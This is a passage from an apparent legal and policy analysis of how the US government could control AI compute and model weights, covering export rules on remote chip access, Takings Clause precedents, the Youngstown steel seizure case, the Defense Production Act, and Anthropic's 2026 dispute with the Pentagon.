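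Later estimates are higher. Anthropic's public filing of October 26, 2026 redacts the total, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) at roughly $800 billion. MarketWatch's figure combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen, so it does not show that Anthropic's fixed obligations grew by $300 billion in a month.

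Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals by stated amount would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, while its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Anthropic will need much higher revenue or a great deal of outside money to meet even its firm commitments for chips, and whoever provides that money may gain influence over the company.

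### Whether a developer can be independent on rented chips

In ordinary business, Anthropic has a good deal of independence from the cloud companies whose chips it rents. It decides what to train on those chips and whom to serve with the resulting models. A cloud company that broke its contract over one of these decisions would risk a lawsuit, damage its own investment in Anthropic's stock, and lose a customer that, in the case of Google or Amazon, has promised it more than $100 billion.

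Anthropic warned investors about its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors. It said their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its business could suffer if they reduce, reprice or end its access to compute. The cloud companies can also see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate their chips. They could also use this power by favoring their own models when capacity is short, which would be subtler than cutting Anthropic off and harder to prove in court.

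A developer can protect itself by using several suppliers. Anthropic has built software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It also plans to lease more computing capacity directly, while other companies provide the land, power and operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays Fortune's reporting. OpenAI likewise rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google.

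These precautions work better against the loss of a small supplier than a large one. Project Rainier alone had capacity equal to about two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated total use at the end of 2025. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it has no idle reserve, and other clouds are unlikely to have half a million idle chips. Money can't quickly replace the lost capacity. The commentator thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has $131 billion on hand, but Anthropic still expects the supply of compute to be the main limit on its industry.

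Using several suppliers also gives a company little protection if they all cut it off at once. Competing suppliers have no obvious reason to do that, but a government could try to make them. The Pentagon's attempt in February 2026 to force military contractors to drop Anthropic would have applied to most of Anthropic's cloud providers at the same time.

When a developer rents its computing power, its private ownership of model weights is a weaker restraint on the state. If the developer refuses a government's request, the government can turn to the cloud company, which has other government business to lose and may care less about the developer's principles. Renting also means that some of the power critics attribute to developers belongs to the companies that own the chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a market can offer several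 models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. A customer who switches models may therefore still be using the same company's machines.

Google and SpaceX are in a stronger position because each owns both its weights and a large stock of chips. They have only their chip suppliers and governments to worry about.

### State control over privately owned chips

A government can control what happens to chips without owning any. The United States does this mainly through export licenses from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company has to apply for a license before shipping a controlled chip to certain countries or customers, and the chip remains private property whether or not BIS grants the license.

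For years, US export controls barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but apparently not from renting them by the hour in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, access to computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the agency's measure of a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets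 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. A frontier developer uses more than a thousand times as many, so small customers can stay under the limit but a company training a frontier model cannot. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data center starts using its installed chips to serve restricted customers above the limit, it needs authorization, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule therefore limits whom the owner can serve with chips it still owns, even if it is a foreign company operating in its own country.

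Other provisions apply earlier in the supply chain. Exporters need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Foundries and packagers face tighter rules when they handle chips for designers without approved or authorized status. Designers in some countries, notably Israel, cannot qualify as authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US government can thus bar a foreign foundry from supplying a foreign designer, which extends its power well beyond chips that American companies own. The same rule removed an unenforced control on exporting model weights.

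BIS's authority over remote access is less certain than its authority over shipments. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice. A cloud owner that challenged the new rule in court could cite the agency's earlier advice, although few companies that depend on BIS for export licenses will want to sue it.

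Enforcement depends on knowing where chips are and who uses them. Exporters rely heavily on records, including a foreign data center's checks on who owns its customers. Location verification would add a technical check, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring it for export-controlled chips. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometers away. This could reveal that a chip sold to a buyer in one region had moved to another. It would not reveal who was renting the chip remotely, so it would help more against smuggling than against the arrangements that the November rule covers.

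Governments also control chips through electricity. A data center needs a grid connection, and public authorities regulate who gets one and who pays for it. Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new connection policy for data centers in 2025 because their growing demand was affecting the security of the electricity system. Ohio introduced special tariffs to shift more of the infrastructure risk onto large users. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large customers. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centers and is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones.

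Grid approval gives a government the most power before a data center opens, when a delay of a year or two can leave the owner with expensive chips losing value in storage. A regulator who grants or refuses a connection decides how much compute a company can run at a site, but not what the company uses it for.

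## Constitutional limits on government seizure

A government may try to seize a company's chips to control what they compute, or its model weights to run a model the company refuses to supply. In the United States, two parts of the Constitution limit the government's power to do so.

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, but an owner generally can't refuse the money and keep the property. The separation of powers, under which Congress makes laws and the president carries them out, can forbid a seizure outright if no statute authorizes it, even if the president offers to pay. A seizure that Congress has authorized still requires compensation.

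Courts developed most of these rules in disputes over land, factories and crops, so the rules apply well to a server hall but rather poorly to a copied file of weights.

### Public use

The Supreme Court reads "public use" as "public purpose," which makes the phrase a weaker restriction than it sounds. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), a struggling Connecticut city condemned private homes for a redevelopment plan that would transfer some of the land to private developers. Five of the nine justices upheld the condemnations because the city expected the plan to bring jobs and tax revenue.

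Seizing a server hall or copying a model for national defense would easily pass this test. The government could probably even give the copy to a rival company. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a federal agency had used one pesticide company's research when considering competitors' applications, and the Supreme Court accepted that promoting competition was a legitimate public purpose.

### Physical appropriation

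When the government physically appropriates property, it owes compensation no matter how small the intrusion or how good the reason. Lawyers call this a per se taking, because courts do not weigh the public benefit against the owner's loss. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), a New York law made landlords accept a cable company's equipment on their buildings. The boxes and wires took up very little of Jean Loretto's roof, but the Court held that any permanent physical occupation is a taking.

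*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the per se rule to movable goods. A federal program had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one season. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) applied the rule to a California regulation that gave union organizers the right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court found a taking because the state had appropriated the growers' right to keep people out, even though the visits were temporary and the organizers took nothing.

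A law that required a cloud company to house an agency's server racks permanently would resemble *Loretto*, and an order to hand over a tenth of its chips would resemble *Horne*. An order giving the agency free access to the company's data center for three hours every night would be close to *Cedar Point*. But *Cedar Point* left room for ordinary inspections, so a licensing law that let officials in to count chips would probably not require compensation.

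An agency that copies a weights file does not occupy or remove any property, and the developer can keep running and selling the model. *Loretto* and *Horne* are therefore poor precedents for the developer. It would do better to rely on *Cedar Point* and argue that a trade secret is mostly a right to exclude others, which the agency appropriated by copying the file. Musser, however, considers the per se rules largely irrelevant to trade secrets, except for the rule on total loss of value.

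### Regulatory takings

A government can also restrict how an owner uses property without seizing it. *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) set the usual test for whether such a restriction is a taking. The city's landmarks law had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower of more than 50 stories above the station. The Court considered how much the law cost the owner, whether it upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it was. It found no taking, since the owner could keep running the station at a profit.

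Under the "total wipeout" rule, a regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of a property is a taking, and courts don't weigh any other factors. Judges disagree about whether the rule applies to property other than land.

The November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips would probably survive the *Penn Central* test. The owner of a server hall can still rent its chips to unrestricted customers, and anyone dealing in advanced chips has had years to adjust to export controls. A permanent ban on deploying a finished model would be a harder case, because the developer would still have the file but might have no way to earn money from it.

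The government does not always have to pay, even when it destroys property completely. During World War II, the Army blew up oil facilities in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court denied the companies compensation for them. Musser notes that emergencies may still excuse the government from paying. An official who ordered a developer to delete weights that a foreign state was about to steal would cite *Caltex*, but the case would be much less useful if the official wanted to keep the weights and use them.

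### Trade secrets as property

Nobody doubts that a server hall is property. For weights, which depend mainly on trade secret law, a developer would need *Monsanto*.

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. It sued to stop the agency from disclosing the data or using them to assess other companies' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognized by state law are property under the Takings Clause. It pointed out that an owner can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, and that the secret passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt.

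Whether the EPA had taken this property depended on what the law promised when Monsanto handed over the data.

| Data submitted | What the law promised | Would disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company and the agency both considered trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise |
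| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years' protection from use for rivals' applications, with much of the data open to public disclosure | No, if it followed the statute |

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in part. She thought that publishing the oldest data would be a taking even if the government had never promised to keep it secret, but that the courts needed more facts to decide whether the agency's internal use was one too. The same distinction matters for model weights, because a trade secret can survive secret use by one agency but not publication.

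A developer that delivers weights to the Pentagon under a contract promising secrecy is in much the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. Congress could try to put developers in Monsanto's position after 1978 by requiring them to deposit weights for safety testing and warning them that other agencies may use the copies. Musser reports that scholars disagree about whether such a warning is enough, since some think the government may not make companies give up property in return for a license. *Horne* supports the developers, because the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for raisins, and it might take the same view of selling access to a model. An agency that copies the weights without asking cannot argue that the developer gave them up voluntarily in exchange for a benefit.

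*Monsanto* also shows why the Takings Clause rarely stops the federal government. A lower court had ordered the EPA not to apply the disputed provisions. The Supreme Court said this was a mistake, because Monsanto could seek compensation under the Tucker Act, which lets people bring money claims against the United States. A developer in the same position could seek compensation but could not stop the agency from running its model.

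State laws are more vulnerable if they provide no way to compensate owners. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. According to Musser, this is the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One applied the total wipeout rule because publishing a trade secret destroys it, while the other thought that rule covered only land and relied on *Penn Central*.

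### xAI's challenge to California

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, is testing how far these precedents protect an AI developer. It is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are and whether they contain personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since the start of 2022. It does not require developers to publish weights or source code, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, points out in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

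xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary of its own the next day. It argues that forced publication of trade secrets is a per se taking and, failing that, a regulatory taking that upsets the expectations on which it invested. It also makes free speech and vagueness claims. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the law's retroactive reach could strengthen the takings claim, because xAI developed some of its models before the law existed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it hard to argue that the law forces anyone to reveal something valuable.

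On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land (2026) reports that he found xAI's complaint too abstract. In it, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap and did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. But he accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, in a passage quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

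xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision as of November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

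The free speech claim in xAI's case may be more important than the takings claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling on free speech would threaten far more legislation. A defeat for xAI on the takings claim would also matter little to a developer whose weights the government had copied, because xAI has so far struggled to identify which of its information is secret and valuable, while that developer could point to a single file.

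### Temporary seizures in wartime

The government may want a data center only for as long as a war lasts. It took over many businesses temporarily during the Second World War, and two of those takeovers led to important decisions on compensation.

*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) arose after the Army ran an Omaha laundry for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant, so its civilian customers went elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the company rent for the building and machines, plus compensation for the temporary loss of its customer routes. Owners who lose their premises usually get nothing for lost customers, on the theory that they can serve those customers from another location.

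*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned a mine that the government had seized in 1943 to avert a national strike. Although the owner's managers stayed on and work continued much as before, the Court found a taking. It made the government pay a little over $2,200 for operating losses caused by a wage increase the government had imposed.

If the Army took over a server hall for two years, it would owe rent for the building and the chips, which lose value quickly. A cloud company with no spare capacity could also claim for lost customers under *Kimball Laundry*. A developer that rented the chips would probably have its own claim for the loss of its lease. Under *Pewee Coal*, the Army could not avoid paying compensation by leaving the company's engineers in charge and describing its own role as supervision.

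These precedents are much less useful to a developer whose weights the Army has copied. The developer still runs its model throughout the war, so it cannot claim for lost rent or for customers who left because its machines were unavailable. It would have to show that the Army or someone else would otherwise have paid for a license.

### Using patented and copyrighted work without permission

Congress has set up a separate procedure for patents and copyrights. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a federal agency may use a patented invention or copy a copyrighted work without permission. The owner can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an order to stop the use. The statute also protects contractors working with the government's authorization, so a patent holder cannot shut down a factory that is making the patented invention for the Pentagon.

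Patent holders need the statute because they may have no constitutional claim. Musser cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that patent holders could not sue the government for a taking when it infringed their patents. In 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as public franchises, which the executive branch can cancel in some circumstances.

Section 1498 would let an agency build its own server hall with a patented cooling system and pay for the invention later. The agency could also use a developer's patented training method, or code that the developer's engineers wrote. But the statute does not cover trade secrets, and weights probably have no copyright, so a developer whose weights the government copied would have to rely on *Monsanto*. The statute also does not help an agency obtain anything secret, so an agency without the weights would still have to get them from somebody.

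### The steel seizure case

A president may not be able to seize property without authority from Congress. The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for April 9, 1952. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger American troops. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. The companies kept title to the mills and could continue paying dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action.

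The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures to prevent strikes. Two statutes did allow the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them, and it considered the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, too slow for the crisis. Black also held that Truman could not rely on his position as commander in chief, because keeping factories open during labor disputes was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers."

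The government also argued that the companies did not need an immediate ruling, since they could recover full compensation later if the seizure proved unlawful. The Court answered that earlier cases cast doubt on this, because the United States might not have to pay for property that its officials took without authority. The damage to a working business is also hard to measure. An owner who faces an unauthorized seizure should therefore ask a court to stop it rather than rely on suing for compensation later.

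Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where authority may be shared or uncertain.
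3. If the action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied, the president's power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes. Courts have used his framework in disputes from the Nixon era to the War on Terror, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*.

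*Youngstown* limits presidents less than the six votes suggest. Only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Tom Clark believed that the president has extensive powers in a grave emergency unless Congress has prescribed a procedure for it. Counting the three dissenters, who would have let Truman keep the mills, five justices either accepted some power to seize without a statute or did not rule it out.

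### Which category would cover model weights

No statute deals specifically with seizing model weights, so the category depends on which older laws a court considers relevant and on exactly what the president does.

The government's best chance of reaching the first category is probably the Selective Service Act of 1948, which Clark discussed. It let the president take possession of a plant whose owner refused or failed to fill an order for goods that the armed forces needed. The provision appears to survive in the current US Code. It fits a chip factory well, but to use it on a data center, the government would have to persuade a court that running an AI model to produce answers counts as producing goods. Officials would also have to place an order first and wait for the owner to refuse it or miss the deadline. The provision would not cover an intelligence agency secretly copying a model's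 weights.

A court may also hesitate to read an old statute broadly enough to cover a new industry. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could license AI models, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's power over matters of great economic or political importance. Licensing is a different power from seizure, but a court that required clear authorization for licensing would probably also require it for seizure, which is the harsher measure.

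If no statute authorized the seizure, the government would argue that it falls in the second category, because Congress has never debated the seizure of weights and so cannot have refused permission. The developer would answer that Congress has already decided how the government may obtain industrial products from unwilling suppliers, and that it let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. That argument would put the seizure in the third category, along with the seizure of the steel mills.

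The developer seems to have the stronger case if the dispute is over contract terms in peacetime and the government has other suppliers. The government's case would be stronger during an attack that only one company's model could help to stop. It could then argue that it faced one of the emergencies that Burton left open, and judges are reluctant to overrule a president on the facts of such an emergency.

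Congress could pass a law authorizing the government to seize model weights and compute, and the government would then only have to compensate the owners. Justice Jackson wrote that only Congress itself can keep its power from slipping away.

*Youngstown* also protects steel mills better than model weights because the mill owners knew at once that they had lost control, while a developer might not know that an agency had copied its weights. Anyone could see that Truman returned the mills after the ruling. If a developer discovered a secret copy and won its case, the court could order the agency to delete the weights but would have great difficulty checking that no copies remained.

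### What the government would pay

Suppose a developer expects a model to earn another $10 billion, including $200 million from a military license. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore interest and assume that courts treat each of the government's actions below as a taking. Compensation then follows the owner's loss:

compensation = value to the owner before the taking − value to the owner after it

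| What the government does | What the owner can still earn | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights secretly and uses them only for military purposes | $9.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Makes a copy that then leaks to the public | $3 billion (assumed) | $7 billion |
| Takes the weights and forbids the owner to use them | Nothing | $10 billion |

The $3 billion after a leak would come from customers who still prefer the developer's own service, perhaps because it is more reliable.

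The government can run the same model in all three cases, but the amount it owes varies by a factor of 50. It owes $7 billion after a leak, when its adversaries have the capability too, but only $200 million if it keeps its copy secret and gains a military advantage.

Courts have long held that just compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the taker gained. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003). Washington State had used the interest on clients' money in lawyers' pooled accounts to pay for legal aid. The Court assumed that this was a taking but held that the state owed nothing, because the clients could not have earned any net interest on their own.

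Actual awards could well be lower than those in the table. The developer has to discover the secret copy before it can claim the $200 million. If it would have refused a military license on principle, the government will argue that the developer lost no fee, although a court might still award the market price of such a license. A leak caused by careless officials might not count as a taking, because the Takings Clause generally covers only the intended or foreseeable results of government action. The developer would then have to sue for negligence, which is subject to other rules and exceptions.

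### Whether the price could include the government's gain

The best reply to this example is that it assumes too low a price. Compensation normally means market value, the amount a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If a model gave the armed forces an advantage worth billions, they would presumably have paid far more than $200 million for it in a free negotiation. The developer has lost the chance to charge that price, so the government's gain is part of the developer's loss. Patent cases offer some support, because courts often base royalties on the license the parties would have negotiated, which depends partly on how much the user benefits.

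This reply works if there are other buyers. If allied governments had bid $2 billion for a similar license, the developer could offer their bids as evidence of its market value. But courts exclude any increase in value that comes from the government's own need for the property. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had requisitioned a tugboat during World War II, when its own demand had driven up the price of tugs. The Supreme Court held that it did not have to pay the increase. The government may be the only lawful buyer for a military version of a frontier model, particularly if export controls prevent the developer from selling it abroad. A court could then disregard much of the value on which the reply depends.

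Even a generous court would compensate only the developer. If the government used the model to watch its own citizens, they would bear much of the harm, but the award would not count their loss because they do not own the weights. The price in a voluntary sale leaves out the same loss, and a government that buys a license for $200 million may gain as much power as one that takes it. But a developer negotiating a sale can refuse, or can insist on a term against surveillance. A taking removes that choice, and market value covers only what the license would have earned, not the loss of the choice itself.

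Forcing access to a model may also work against the government's own interests. In jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former employee of a frontier developer calls forced access to an existing model "a depreciating asset," because competitors would overtake it within months. The essay also presents a thought experiment in which investors mark down the company once they believe the government might requisition its technology. The company then struggles to pay for compute, loses researchers and falls behind. A government that wanted a steady supply of frontier models would have good reason to avoid this outcome. It would matter less if the government needed the model only for a single operation, or could copy it secretly and come back for the next version.

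## Government compulsion without a change of owner

A government that wants a steady supply of new models may do better to leave the developer in private hands and give it orders. The owner keeps title, but the government decides some of what the owner must supply, change or withhold. In the US, the government can require a company to sell under the Defense Production Act (DPA), forbid it to sell abroad under export controls, and exclude it as a supplier under procurement law if an agency considers it a security risk. Anthropic faced all three in 2026, although the government only threatened to use the DPA.

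### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The original act had seven titles, of which Titles I, III and VII remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title II, the one that let the government take property, expired in 1953.

| Title | What it lets the president do | Possible use on an AI company |
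|---|---|---|
| I | Put defense orders first, make companies accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities | Move an agency to the front of the queue for a model or for chips |
| II (expired 1953) | Requisition property and pay for it | Take the chips in a data center |
| III | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments | Help finance a chip factory |
| VII | Collect information and arrange voluntary agreements between companies | Require reports on training runs |

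If Title II of the DPA were still in force, a president who seized chips could claim authority from Congress, which Truman lacked in *Youngstown*. Without Title II, the government can use the DPA to direct what an owner does with its property, but not to take ownership of that property.

Under Title III, the government pays companies, so a company can decline, but the sums are large. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidize favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense.

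In 2023, President Biden used Title VII in Executive Order 14110 to require AI companies to report on their training activities, model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. President Trump later rescinded the order. Title VII also covers voluntary agreements, which let competing firms work together on a defense problem. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump invoked that power in June 2026 to deal with bottlenecks in munitions production.

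Title I is the part of the DPA that lets the government override a company's refusal. Its most common use is the priority order, which a company has to fill before its other orders. If an agency placed one for a large block of computing time, the cloud company would have to serve the agency before its ordinary customers. The agency pays for what it gets, and the DPA protects the company from damages claims by customers whose orders it had to delay.

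Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government used allocation in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and again during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Apart from the pandemic, it has hardly used allocation since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to decide how far the power goes.

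To control the general civilian supply of a material, the president must find under the statute that it is scarce and critical, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips could meet this test. A file of weights is harder to call scarce, since anyone who has it can copy it, although the service built on it may be short of capacity.

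### An existing product or a retrained model

The Pentagon's threat to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026 raised the question of what Title I can require from an AI developer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the answer depends on whether the government wants the existing model without the contract terms that limit its use, or wants the company to train a different model. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but his analysis of the DPA concedes a lot to the government.

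If the government demanded Claude without the ban on mass surveillance, it could argue that the product is the same, with unchanged weights and capabilities, and that only the terms of sale differ. The allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is part of the service it sells and that it doesn't offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. Federal regulations give Anthropic some support, because by default a company may reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

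A demand to retrain Claude looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, who argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make. The major questions doctrine, which also makes courts reluctant to find AI licensing powers in old statutes, supports Baker's reading.

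The closest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in courts' powers, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly authorizes the president to compel production. The government would therefore have a stronger case against an AI developer than it had against Apple.

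Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites expressing a message she rejected. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) applies this ruling to Anthropic, arguing that the company would have had to create new models that would take part in domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare. The argument assumes that training a model is expression, which is unsettled. It also applies less well to a demand for new contract terms, since deleting a clause doesn't require anyone to create a model.

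A cloud company that hosts a model might also receive a Title I order. A court would then have to decide whether the DPA can make the company supply a model it has no right to license.

A developer that received an order would probably comply under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. It may also give in before there is any order to challenge. Baker observes that a government can get what it wants through consultation just because it might have the legal power to compel it.

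### Whether the act outlived its expiry date

Most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill to extend them to 2031, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House bill would also limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That might not restrain a determined president much, since he declares national emergencies himself.

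The administration treated the act as in force after the deadline. On October 22 Trump invoked it to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) shows that he relied on Section 303. That section is in Title III, which was due to expire with Title I, so Congress had probably extended the act in some form. The determination is only indirect evidence of an extension, because a president can't revive an expired statute by citing it. A company that received a Title I order after September would have good reason to check first that the act had been extended.

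### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The applicant still owns the invention but can't publish it, patent it abroad without permission, or receive a US patent while the order lasts. An order runs for up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. Applicants can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for the government's use of the invention. Those who disobey an order can go to prison for up to two years.

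The act doesn't suit frontier AI well because an order under it depends on a patent application. Developers can't patent their weights, and they keep most of their methods as trade secrets, so the patent office sees neither the weights nor those methods. A developer that applied to patent a much cheaper way of training models could still receive an order.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment somebody produces it, even a private citizen with no government connection. If a model could reliably produce such designs, the government might argue that its weights contain restricted data. A court would then have to decide whether a capability stored in billions of numbers counts as information about weapons.

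### Export controls on models

Export controls can cover weights as well as chips. In January 2025 BIS, the agency that licenses chip exports, created the first US control aimed at weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and removed the control on weights in November 2026.

BIS can still write a new rule. It can also require a single company to get a license for a particular product by sending it a letter, as it did with Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022. Such a letter can take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation.

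A government order seems likely to have caused the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, since Fried and the Cairo Review both describe temporary government restrictions on the company's models. An export control doesn't have to forbid all domestic use of a model, but US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that couldn't check every user's nationality might therefore have to suspend a model for everyone to be sure of complying.

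Owners have few ways to fight export controls in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. Constitutional claims remain possible. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require a license to export it. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The speech argument is harder to make for weights than for source code, because people don't write weights and can't read them.

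### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two restrictions on military use. With them in place, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

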